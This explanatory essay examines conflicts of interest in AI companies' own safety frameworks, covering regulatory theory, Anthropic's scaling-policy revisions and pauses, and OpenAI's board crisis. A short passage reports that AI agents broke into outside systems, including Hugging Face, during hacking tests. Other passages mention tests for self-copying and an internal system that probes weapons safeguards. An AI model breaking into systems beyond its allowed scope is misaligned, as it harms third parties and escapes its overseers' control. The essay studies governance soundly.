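# Conflicts of Interest in AI Companies' Own Safety Rules, and the Checks That Governments and Nonprofits Can Add

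## Why a company's safety rules can conflict with its interests

The most capable AI models are trained by a small number of companies, usually called frontier developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of them have written a safety framework, which is a policy on which capabilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping to build a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and which safeguards must then be in place. Some governments now require companies to publish these documents, but the companies still write most of their content. They also choose most of the tests, interpret the results and decide what to do next.

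Self-regulation means that a company writes and applies its own rules, and the standard worry about it is conflict of interest. A person has a conflict of interest when others trust her to judge on their behalf and she stands to gain or lose by the judgement. A judge has one, for example, if she owns shares in a company that appears in her court. She has it even if she is honest, or leans against the company to be safe. The usual remedy is therefore to assign the case to another judge, without investigating the first judge's character.

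This sort of pressure can easily affect decisions about AI safety, because tests of a new model often give ambiguous results. A committee that wants to release the model can choose the more convenient of two defensible readings without anyone lying. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopolies, accepts that many people in the industry are sincere in their views on safety, but he also sees a commercial motive.

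### Where the conflict comes from

The most obvious source of conflict is revenue. A new model brings in customers, and a delay sends some of them to competitors. Investors add to the pressure, since the companies have spent enormous sums expecting growth and some now want to sell shares to the public. Von Thun thinks the companies' lead is fragile, and Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading closed American ones by little more than four months. If that is right, a company that spent four months on extra testing would lose most of its lead over them.

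Pay adds to this conflict. Technology companies commonly pay staff partly in shares, so the people who test a model and those who sign off the tests may own shares whose price depends on the launch. A researcher who recommends a delay may then lose money if the company follows her advice, and so may her colleagues.

Rivalry between AI companies would matter even if nobody cared about money. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* describes the largest firms as hostages of one another, because when one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow.

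The last source of conflict is peculiar to this industry. Several frontier developers began with the belief that powerful AI is coming whatever they do, and that it is better for careful people to build it. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, states that the organisation must be at the cutting edge to have much influence on how AI affects society. For anyone who believes this, falling behind is a safety problem in itself. The belief complicates decisions about whether to delay, because developers then have both a commercial and a moral reason to go ahead.

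The conflict can also produce rules that are too strict for other companies. In TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy*, David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried that large companies may push for requirements that smaller ones cannot meet.

### An illustration: release now or wait

The following numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any real risk. A company has a model ready to release. Releasing it now earns the company $1 billion more than waiting for further safety work. Releasing it now also carries a 1% chance of $500 billion of harm, and waiting would remove that chance. The company can lose at most $20 billion, because that is all it has and its shareholders are not liable for the rest.

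| | Company | Society |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss if the harm happens | $20 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss at a 1% chance | $0.2 billion | $5 billion |
| Balance | +$0.8 billion | −$4 billion |
| Chance of harm above which waiting is better | 5% | 0.2% |

So the company releases. Its managers need not be reckless or misinformed; they have simply counted the losses that would reach them. The last row matters most. At any risk between 0.2% and 5%, a company that knows the risk exactly will still release a model that society would hold back. (The table leaves out what users gain from having the model earlier. If that came to more than $4 billion, society would want the release too.)

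Liability, the duty to pay for damage, changes the $20 billion that the company stands to lose. At a 1% risk, the company would wait only if it stood to lose more than $100 billion, and no court can collect that much from a company with $20 billion. Compulsory insurance might work better because an insurer would charge for the risk in advance.

Fines reduce the $1 billion. A regulator can fine a company for skipping a required safeguard whether or not harm follows, so the fine doesn't depend on the size of any disaster. To deter the company, the expected fine has to exceed $0.8 billion. If the regulator catches half of all breaches, each fine has to exceed $1.6 billion.

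Outside testing can improve the 1% estimate. If a tester finds that the true figure is 6%, the company's own expected loss is $1.2 billion, and it delays the release on its own. If the figure is 0.1%, society's expected loss is only $0.5 billion, and release is in everyone's interest. But if the tester confirms the 1%, the company still releases. In that middle range, a test result changes the company's decision only if a customer, an insurer or a regulator acts on it.

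Competition raises the cost of waiting above $1 billion. If a rival is about to launch, waiting might cost the company $3 billion, and it will then accept any risk up to 15%. The rival's own model may also cause the same harm, in which case waiting no longer removes the danger and the argument for it is even weaker.

All this assumes that someone senior weighs the profit from breaking a rule against the likely penalty. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982), a law-review article on corporate crime, describes a case where nobody did. Allied Chemical made about $600,000 a year from a product called Kepone, which it unlawfully discharged into the James River in Virginia. The discharge eventually cost the company almost $30 million, about fifty times the annual profit. A penalty that large should have been enough to deter the company, but its chief executive did not know what Kepone was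 until the scandal broke.

Outsiders also usually have no source for the 1% except the company. Economists call this information asymmetry: one side knows much more than the other about something that matters to both. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information, which seldom reveals the exact test conditions or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer gives deeper access, it does so under a private contract and has considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of the work.

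### The case for letting companies write the rules

There is still a serious case for company-written rules, and Braithwaite made much of it himself. He drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives, and many of his examples come from drug companies. One American drug firm sent three inspectors to an Australian subsidiary twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year and gave warning. The company's inspectors were often better trained, and colleagues talked to them. One executive explained that staff had instructions to answer only the questions government inspectors asked, whereas the firm's own inspectors could ask anyone anything.

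Insiders can also run checks that officials cannot. One quality manager suspected that his laboratory would dismiss any weak test result as a mistake, so he slipped understrength samples into the batch to see whether anyone would notice. Government inspectors had no legal power to do this. A frontier developer's safety staff can similarly examine versions of a model that nobody outside the company has seen, and question the engineers who trained them.

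Company-written rules also can change faster and leave more room to experiment. Braithwaite observes that regulations lock in the methods of the year they were written, while a company can change its own rule as soon as it finds a better method. Some drug executives complained to him that official standards had forced them to use second-best controls. This is probably the strongest argument on the companies' side in AI, where a testing method may be out of date within months. But a company can loosen its rules as quickly as it can improve them, and Anthropic's changes to its own scaling policy have prompted that complaint.

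Governments also write bad rules. Braithwaite cites research on an American rule that required coal plants across the country to use the same pollution-control technology. Some companies responded by switching to dirtier coal, and their total pollution went up. Tightening a sensible standard too far can also backfire, because more firms will decide that risking a penalty is cheaper than complying. Outside rules may also weaken a firm's sense of responsibility. An Australian drug executive told Braithwaite that if his company fudged a result, it was the health department's job to find out.

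The remaining argument concerns reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, public support for nuclear power in the United States fell to 46%, from 69% two years earlier, and one operator's failure hurt all the others. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year to improve safety at its plants. Live Science offers this as a model for AI companies, arguing that self-preservation works even without benevolence. It is a fair precedent, but the institute was created only after an accident, and it worked alongside national regulators and international inspection.

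The closest thing to a measured success also relied on government authority. In 1968 the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry body, inspected 45% of its member firms. The following year, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the government regulator, inspected 5.5% of the dealers outside the association. But the association was checking compliance with the Commission's rules, under a federal statute. It later became part of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, used that authority as the model for an AI standards body in July 2026. An AI body based on this model should also have a statute behind it.

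Braithwaite concluded that companies may be more capable than governments of regulating corporate conduct but are not necessarily more willing. A voluntary programme will stop misconduct that costs the firm money and some that makes no financial difference. It will also stop some that is profitable in the short run, if the firm wants its staff to take the rules seriously. Beyond those cases managers will commonly ignore the programme, and the release in the example above is well beyond them. Concern for reputation does not reliably prevent such misconduct either. Two competitors of the drug maker Richardson-Merrell tested its drug MER/29 and found it dangerous. They told Richardson-Merrell, which ignored them, and told nobody else.

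Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* points out that AI companies' considerable expertise does not remove their commercial interest in seeming safe.

### Dividing the work

One response is for companies to supply the expertise, governments to enforce the rules, and nonprofits to check the evidence independently of both. Companies would then contribute their knowledge without making the final decision. However, governments and nonprofits each have a weakness of their own.

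The classic weakness of government oversight is regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Bribery can cause it, but long acquaintance and dependence on the industry's advice more often do. Braithwaite quotes a former head of the American drug manufacturers' association boasting that his members had commented on 60 proposed regulations in three or four years. At least a third of the proposals never reached final form, and every one included a significant part of the association's suggestions. Bruce Schneier, a public-policy lecturer at Harvard, told TechTarget in 2024 that American AI policy had gone further than regulatory capture and that the companies were "making the rules" themselves.

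Regulatory capture is easier when an agency lacks technical skill. An agency that cannot evaluate a model has to ask someone who can, and the best-informed people available generally work for the developer. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone will have enough technical expertise, staff and agility.

Nonprofits have fewer commercial temptations, but they depend on others for money and access. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have become far more important, but that nobody has settled who should pay them, how much they may see or whom they report to. Being paid by the company under inspection is a known hazard, and a field experiment with paid auditors has shown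 how much it can distort their reports. Trust is also in question because many safety specialists learned their trade inside the industry. Olson (2026) writes in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people really trust either the industry or the safety advocates who come from deep inside it.

Two older ideas from the study of regulation deal with these weaknesses directly. Neither had anything to do with AI.

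### Enforced self-regulation

Braithwaite proposes that the government require each company to write rules for its own circumstances, and that breaking a rule be an offense once an agency has approved it. Citizens' groups can comment on the rules before the agency approves them or sends them back. The agency may not approve anything below a minimum set by the legislature. The company pays for an internal compliance group to police the rules. Government inspectors spend most of their time checking that this group is independent and tough, and make occasional spot checks of their own.

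Under Braithwaite's scheme, if managers overrule the compliance group, its director must report it to the agency, and failing to do so is a crime. The group's routine reports stay private only as long as managers follow its advice. This privacy is meant to keep the reports frank. When the Food and Drug Administration made drug laboratories set up internal quality units, the industry objected that the units would stop writing frankly if officials could read everything they wrote, and the agency agreed not to ask for their findings. The same problem arises for a frontier developer's internal safety team, whose memos are valuable mainly because they are candid.

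Parts of the scheme already existed in 1982. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and the government approved them. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company went to jail for sixty days for departing from the approved plan. Braithwaite knew of no other executive who had gone to prison for breaking a privately written rule. A court also held Chrysler to the specifications in its own application, upholding penalties for cars that differed from them even though Chrysler argued that their emissions were still within the federal limit.

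Braithwaite acknowledged weaknesses in this approach. Companies would get provisions that favor them past the agency, because their lawyers would spend more time on the text than any official could. He conceded that he had no satisfactory answer to this, except that firms evade every kind of rule. The compliance group's independence can't be guaranteed either. Even if management loses control over the group's promotions and budget, it can still refuse its travel requests or give it the worst offices. For some hazards, Braithwaite rejected company-specific rules. He thought the limit on coal dust, for example, should be national, and that a mine that could not meet it should close.

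A safety framework alone supplies only the first step of this model, the company-written rule. The later steps may also be harder in AI than in mining. Mine officials could approve a routine roof plan in a couple of working days because people had long understood why roofs fall. An agency that had to approve a threshold for dangerous capabilities would be judging a much newer science, and would probably rely on the company's own account of it.

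### Tripartism

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) observe that whatever helps a regulator and a firm cooperate also helps the firm capture the regulator. Both cooperation and corruption grow when the same inspector deals with the same few firms year after year. Agencies can rotate their inspectors or limit their discretion to reduce corruption, but then they lose the cooperation too.

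Their alternative is to add a third party, a public interest group, with the right to see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with the firm, and sue or prosecute under the same law. Their simplest example is a workplace where elected union safety representatives accompany the government inspector, get copies of the report, and can bring a case themselves if the inspector fails to act on a violation. By the time they wrote this proposal, most Australian states had moved in this direction.

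The explanation of why this makes capture harder starts from a model of pollution control by the political scientist John Scholz. In the model, the firm either complies with the spirit of the rules or evades them, and the agency is either flexible or strict.

| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
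| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

In the short run, the agency and the firm each do better by being uncooperative, whatever the other does. But if neither cooperates, both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. When they deal with each other repeatedly, the agency can avoid this outcome by staying flexible while the firm complies and punishing it when it does not.

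Capture can stop an agency from punishing a firm that evades the rules. Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture as a weight, α, between 0 and 1, that the agency puts on the firm's interests, leaving 1 − α for the public's. Suppose the public and the firm each score their four outcomes from 4 (best) down to 1. The public gives leniency toward an evading firm a 1 and the firm gives it a 4, so a captured agency values leniency at (1 − α) × 1 + α × 4, or 1 + 3α. Both give punishment a 2, so the agency values it at 2 as well. Once α exceeds one third, the agency prefers leniency.

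Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to favor the company it regulates, may not always be bad. A little sympathy for the company may stop the agency from adding new demands when the company is already cooperating, which benefits everyone. Capture is harmful when the agency fails to punish a company that evades the rules.

Adding third-party groups makes capture more expensive without increasing what the firm gains from it. Any one group can bring a case, so a firm that wants to evade safely has to win over every group as well as the agency. In the table, evading a flexible agency saves the firm $1 million a year compared with complying. If winning over the agency costs $400,000 a year, capture is profitable. If the firm must also win over two groups at $400,000 each, the total is $1.2 million and capture loses money. Some groups may also be impossible to buy. Ayres and Braithwaite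 ask what company would be foolish enough to offer a bribe to Ralph Nader, the American consumer campaigner.

The argument depends on the group knowing whether the firm is complying. A group that cannot tell does best to attack the firm every time, because in the table strictness removes 25 more tons whether the firm complies or evades. Complying then does not protect a firm from attack. An informed group can sue only the firms that evade.

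This leaves the question of who watches the watchdog. Appointing a second watchdog only raises the same question again. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow an answer from economics, where even a monopolist may keep prices down if a competitor could easily enter the market. In their version, which they call contestable guardianship, every member of every interested group should be able to see what the regulator, firm and watchdog have agreed, so that rivals can expose a watchdog's leader who betrays the group's interests and take over the role.

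Critics object that a group may be too zealous, because it may depend on conflict and have no use for a reasonable settlement. Scholz found, across thirty-four American states, that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that he measured involvement by the number of complaints, which workers may file because enforcement is poor, and that groups behave more responsibly once they have real power. Their reply is plausible but mostly theoretical. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* raises a second objection, that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly and in how many ways interest groups exert influence, and a price per group is certainly a crude picture of that influence.

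Frontier AI is also a poor fit for contestable guardianship because that model needs many groups and open information. AI has only a handful of evaluators, and some information is sometimes worth keeping secret, such as the precise way to break an AI system's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. This protects the secrets, but a rival group that wanted to challenge the auditor's judgement would have to do so without seeing the evidence.

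## Anthropic rewrites its own scaling policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was the first frontier developer to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised in it to stop training more capable models if the safeguards for them were not ready (Anthropic, 2023). It withdrew that promise in February 2026. The change matters beyond Anthropic because 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI.

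### The 2023 policy

The policy dealt with catastrophes caused directly by an AI model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous microbes. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested for an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

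Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic had to have the first ready before it trained the model, because someone might steal it. At level 3, security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to get the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and governments could get them only at significant expense. Anthropic had to have the second set ready before anyone used the model, including its own staff. Among other things, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours on each topic trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model without succeeding.

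Anthropic planned to test for the next level every three months, and also whenever the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. It set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the computing power at which it expected real danger. If a model fell just short of the trigger, its computing power could grow fourfold before the next test and still be only two-thirds of the way to the danger point.

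If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it would write a better test, amend the policy and resume training. If the danger was real, training would stay paused until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed the danger point, staff would lock down access to its weights, and the chief executive and the head of security would help decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

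An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, had to make sure the company followed the policy. This officer reported every quarter to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its directors. The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, as long as Anthropic published the change before it took effect.

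The trust could not veto changes to the policy, and nobody outside the company had to approve them. The promise to pause therefore held only as long as the board wanted to keep it. Anthropic said it might loosen the rules substantially in an emergency, if a rogue state or similar actor was close to causing a global catastrophe. It would then consult governments and make its case publicly as far as possible. But the board could also amend the policy under its ordinary powers, without an emergency.

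### What version 3.0 changed

After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened in May 2025 with a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 and separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

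| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses training or delays release | Anthropic must delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Set measures for level 3, with level 4 to follow | A strong argument that the risk is contained, recommended to the whole industry |
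| Competitors' models are also dangerous | This does not make a dangerous Anthropic model acceptable | Anthropic may count this in favour of going ahead |
| Regular reports | Quarterly, to the board and the trust | Every three to six months, to the public |
| Who can amend the policy | The board, after consulting the trust | The board, in consultation with the trust |

Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and that its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. The company concedes that it will often lack the information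 to tell whether either situation applies.

Version 3.0 reverses a principle on competitors' models by letting Anthropic argue that its own model adds little to a danger that others have already created. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve. Anthropic must also describe the competition and explain what it did to warn the public and press for regulation. The new version has no equivalent of the 2023 promise to plan the company's finances around a pause.

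Anthropic has replaced the old promise with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals on which it grades itself in public. It does not regard the goals as hard commitments, but says it will try not to weaken one simply because it has failed to meet it. It also publishes Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report and decide what to train or release. They normally tell the board and the trust afterwards.

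Outside review is the most promising addition, though the requirement takes effect late. At least one outside expert must read a nearly complete Risk Report and publish an opinion on it, but only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic defined a highly capable model as one that could fit two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can criticise it freely as long as they protect confidential details. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said that none of its models required such a review yet, although it was already running trials.

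Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had gone through four more revisions by July 2026. The April revision strengthened the checks by letting the trust demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. The July revision reduced the number of employees who must see the full Risk Report, from everyone with ordinary clearance to at least 200 people. It also changed the threshold for automated AI research, so that a model no longer crosses it if overall AI progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic said the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. But version 3.0 had tied outside review and the duty to delay to that same threshold, so Anthropic decides when its own duties begin.

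### The argument from competition

Anthropic made the change mainly because it thought a pause by one company might not make anyone safer. If it stopped while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the more careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely.

Extending the earlier release example, again with invented numbers, shows why this could persuade even a company that cared about all the harm it might cause. Two companies each have a model ready, and each would give up $1 billion by waiting. If both release, there is a 1% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. If only one does, the chance is still 0.9%, because either model alone could cause the disaster almost as easily as both together.

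A company that waits alone pays $1 billion to reduce the expected harm by $0.5 billion (0.1% of $500 billion), so neither company has a good reason to wait alone. But if both wait, they pay a total of $2 billion to avoid $5 billion of expected harm.

The argument depends heavily on the 0.9% figure. If Anthropic's model were well ahead, its rivals could not yet cause the same disaster, and a pause would remove most of the danger. This is why version 3.0 keeps a duty to delay when the company is in the lead. A pause would also be worth more if it led competitors to pause too or governments to act. Anthropic doubted that governments would act, because policy had shifted toward economic growth and competition between countries.

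The company also argued that it might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining levels 4 and 5 so loosely that they were easy to meet, but it decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

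OpenAI had allowed for the same problem ten months earlier. Its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets it adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Each company judges the evidence about its competitors itself. But OpenAI's requirements stay in force if it doesn't know what they are doing, whereas Anthropic's duty to delay applies only if it has good evidence about them.

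### Retreat or correction

Anthropic may have kept its rule only while the rule was easy to follow. It turned on its level 3 safeguards in May 2025, which by its own account was a reasonable burden. It gave up the promise to pause as more demanding requirements came closer. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder.

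Some earlier revisions fit the same pattern. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days late, and the revised policy doubled the interval between tests to six months. In 2023 it had promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it turned on the level 3 safeguards. In May it also stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

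Anthropic gave a reason for each of these changes, and some of the reasons are good. Rushed tests had been crowding out better ones, and at level 3 the company was more worried about thousands of people misusing a model than about one employee stealing it. The 2024 revision also added a threshold for AI research. But outsiders had no way to hold Anthropic to its original wording. California can now penalise a company for breaking its published framework.

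The other reading is that Anthropic corrected a rule that no company could have kept alone. The 2023 policy assumed that tests would show fairly clearly when a model became dangerous, and they didn't. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high. Even a long laboratory trial had ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic turned on its level 3 safeguards without being certain that they were required, so it did not always choose the most convenient interpretation.

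The old rule may also have encouraged bad judgement. If a company has to stop work whenever its own staff declare a model dangerous, the staff have a strong reason not to. Without that requirement, they may find it easier to describe the risks candidly. GovAI concluded that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that the company won't follow. It added that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

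The evidence fits both readings, and probably both are partly true. Neither gives much reason to rely on a company's promise, because on either reading Anthropic would not bind itself to an expensive pause while its competitors carried on. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in version 3.0, writing that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

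Before version 3.0, Karnofsky (2024) had defended such revisions more generally in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argued that safety frameworks should start as rough drafts, much as technology companies release early products and improve them, because proper risk management took decades to develop in other industries and nobody can study accidents involving AI systems that do not exist yet. He thought the realistic alternative to a vague framework was usually no framework at all, so critics should pay less attention to how rigorous a framework is and more to how often companies revise it and whether they settle the questions they have left open.

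Karnofsky, who wrote one of the best-known defences of company-written frameworks, stood to gain from them. He disclosed in the article that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic soon afterwards and led the work on version 3.0. These interests do not make his argument wrong.

Karnofsky's argument works better for revisions that improve a safeguard than for those that remove one. When a company makes a product worse, its customers usually complain, and they can leave. Most of the people at risk from an AI catastrophe are not customers and have no comparable way to object. By his own test, version 3.0 has a mixed record. Anthropic publishes much more about its reasoning than it did in 2023, but it never defined the level 4 safeguards it had left for later.

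The Roadmap is a test of whether softer goals still have an effect. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. This is encouraging, although Anthropic both chose the goal and judged whether it had been met.

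### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 without a law requiring it. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run of this kind until the end of the month. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside systems during tests, halted hacking tests run by outsiders and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

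These pauses show that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. However, both followed embarrassing incidents, when a company has its reputation to protect and may have to answer to courts or politicians.

Anthropic's later pause is better evidence of self-restraint. In November, its chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The company postponed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, from November to January, which is a long delay when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work.

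Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. The company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to help research later ones.

It is hard to say how much the pause cost Anthropic. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. The jump could have had several causes, but if investors value caution, a pause is less of a sacrifice than the simple comparison of revenue and risk suggests, and companies might pause more often. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does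 not.

The company also decides how long such a pause lasts. In *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, Johnson (2026) reports that Amodei said he could extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. He could also end it if competitors began to pull ahead. Amodei does not want the industry to depend on decisions like his own. He has called for a law that would let regulators block a company from training or releasing a model they judged too dangerous, Mathur reports.

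## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its control over the company

A company can also try to remove the conflict of interest by giving the final say to people who do not profit from its products. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, made the best-known attempt. Its nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive, and did so in November 2023. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

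### The original design

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Donations could not pay for enough computing power, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

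OpenAI also capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Any profit beyond that would have gone to the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The cap mattered mainly if OpenAI became extremely profitable. Below it, investors gained as much from another dollar of profit as they would in any other company. The cap therefore did little to reduce the pressure to launch a particular model, and it was up to the board to resist that pressure.

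### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at OpenAI: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. According to court testimony reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), Sutskever had spent months gathering evidence against Altman.

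On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors voted to dismiss Altman. The board said he had been "not consistently candid" with it but gave almost no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chair and resigned from the company. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, learned of the decision shortly before the public did.

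Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. On Sunday night the board chose a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, instead of taking Altman back. Within hours Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever also signed, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

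Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer seat, which it later gave up. Altman returned to the board in March 2024.

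### Whether safety was the cause

People still disagree about why the board acted. It never publicly accused Altman of preparing to release a dangerous model. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI did not publish the full report, and Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had gotten their seats through the agreement that brought Altman back.

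Testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since connected the question of trust to safety. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that ChatGPT was released without any communication with it (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Both women have ties to OpenAI's competitors. Murati runs her own AI company, and Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

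The dismissal was about candour, but it also had to do with safety, because directors who meet a few times a year depend on the chief executive to tell them what the company is doing. If they can't trust his account, they can't oversee safety, even if no particular model worries them.

### What Toner and McCauley concluded

In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that their experience had convinced them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They thought OpenAI's structure had been worth trying, but said governments now had to regulate the industry. Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the former directors' account of events, cited WilmerHale's findings and said they had found Altman forthcoming. They also said OpenAI supported effective regulation, so the two sides disagreed more about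 Altman than about the need for regulation.

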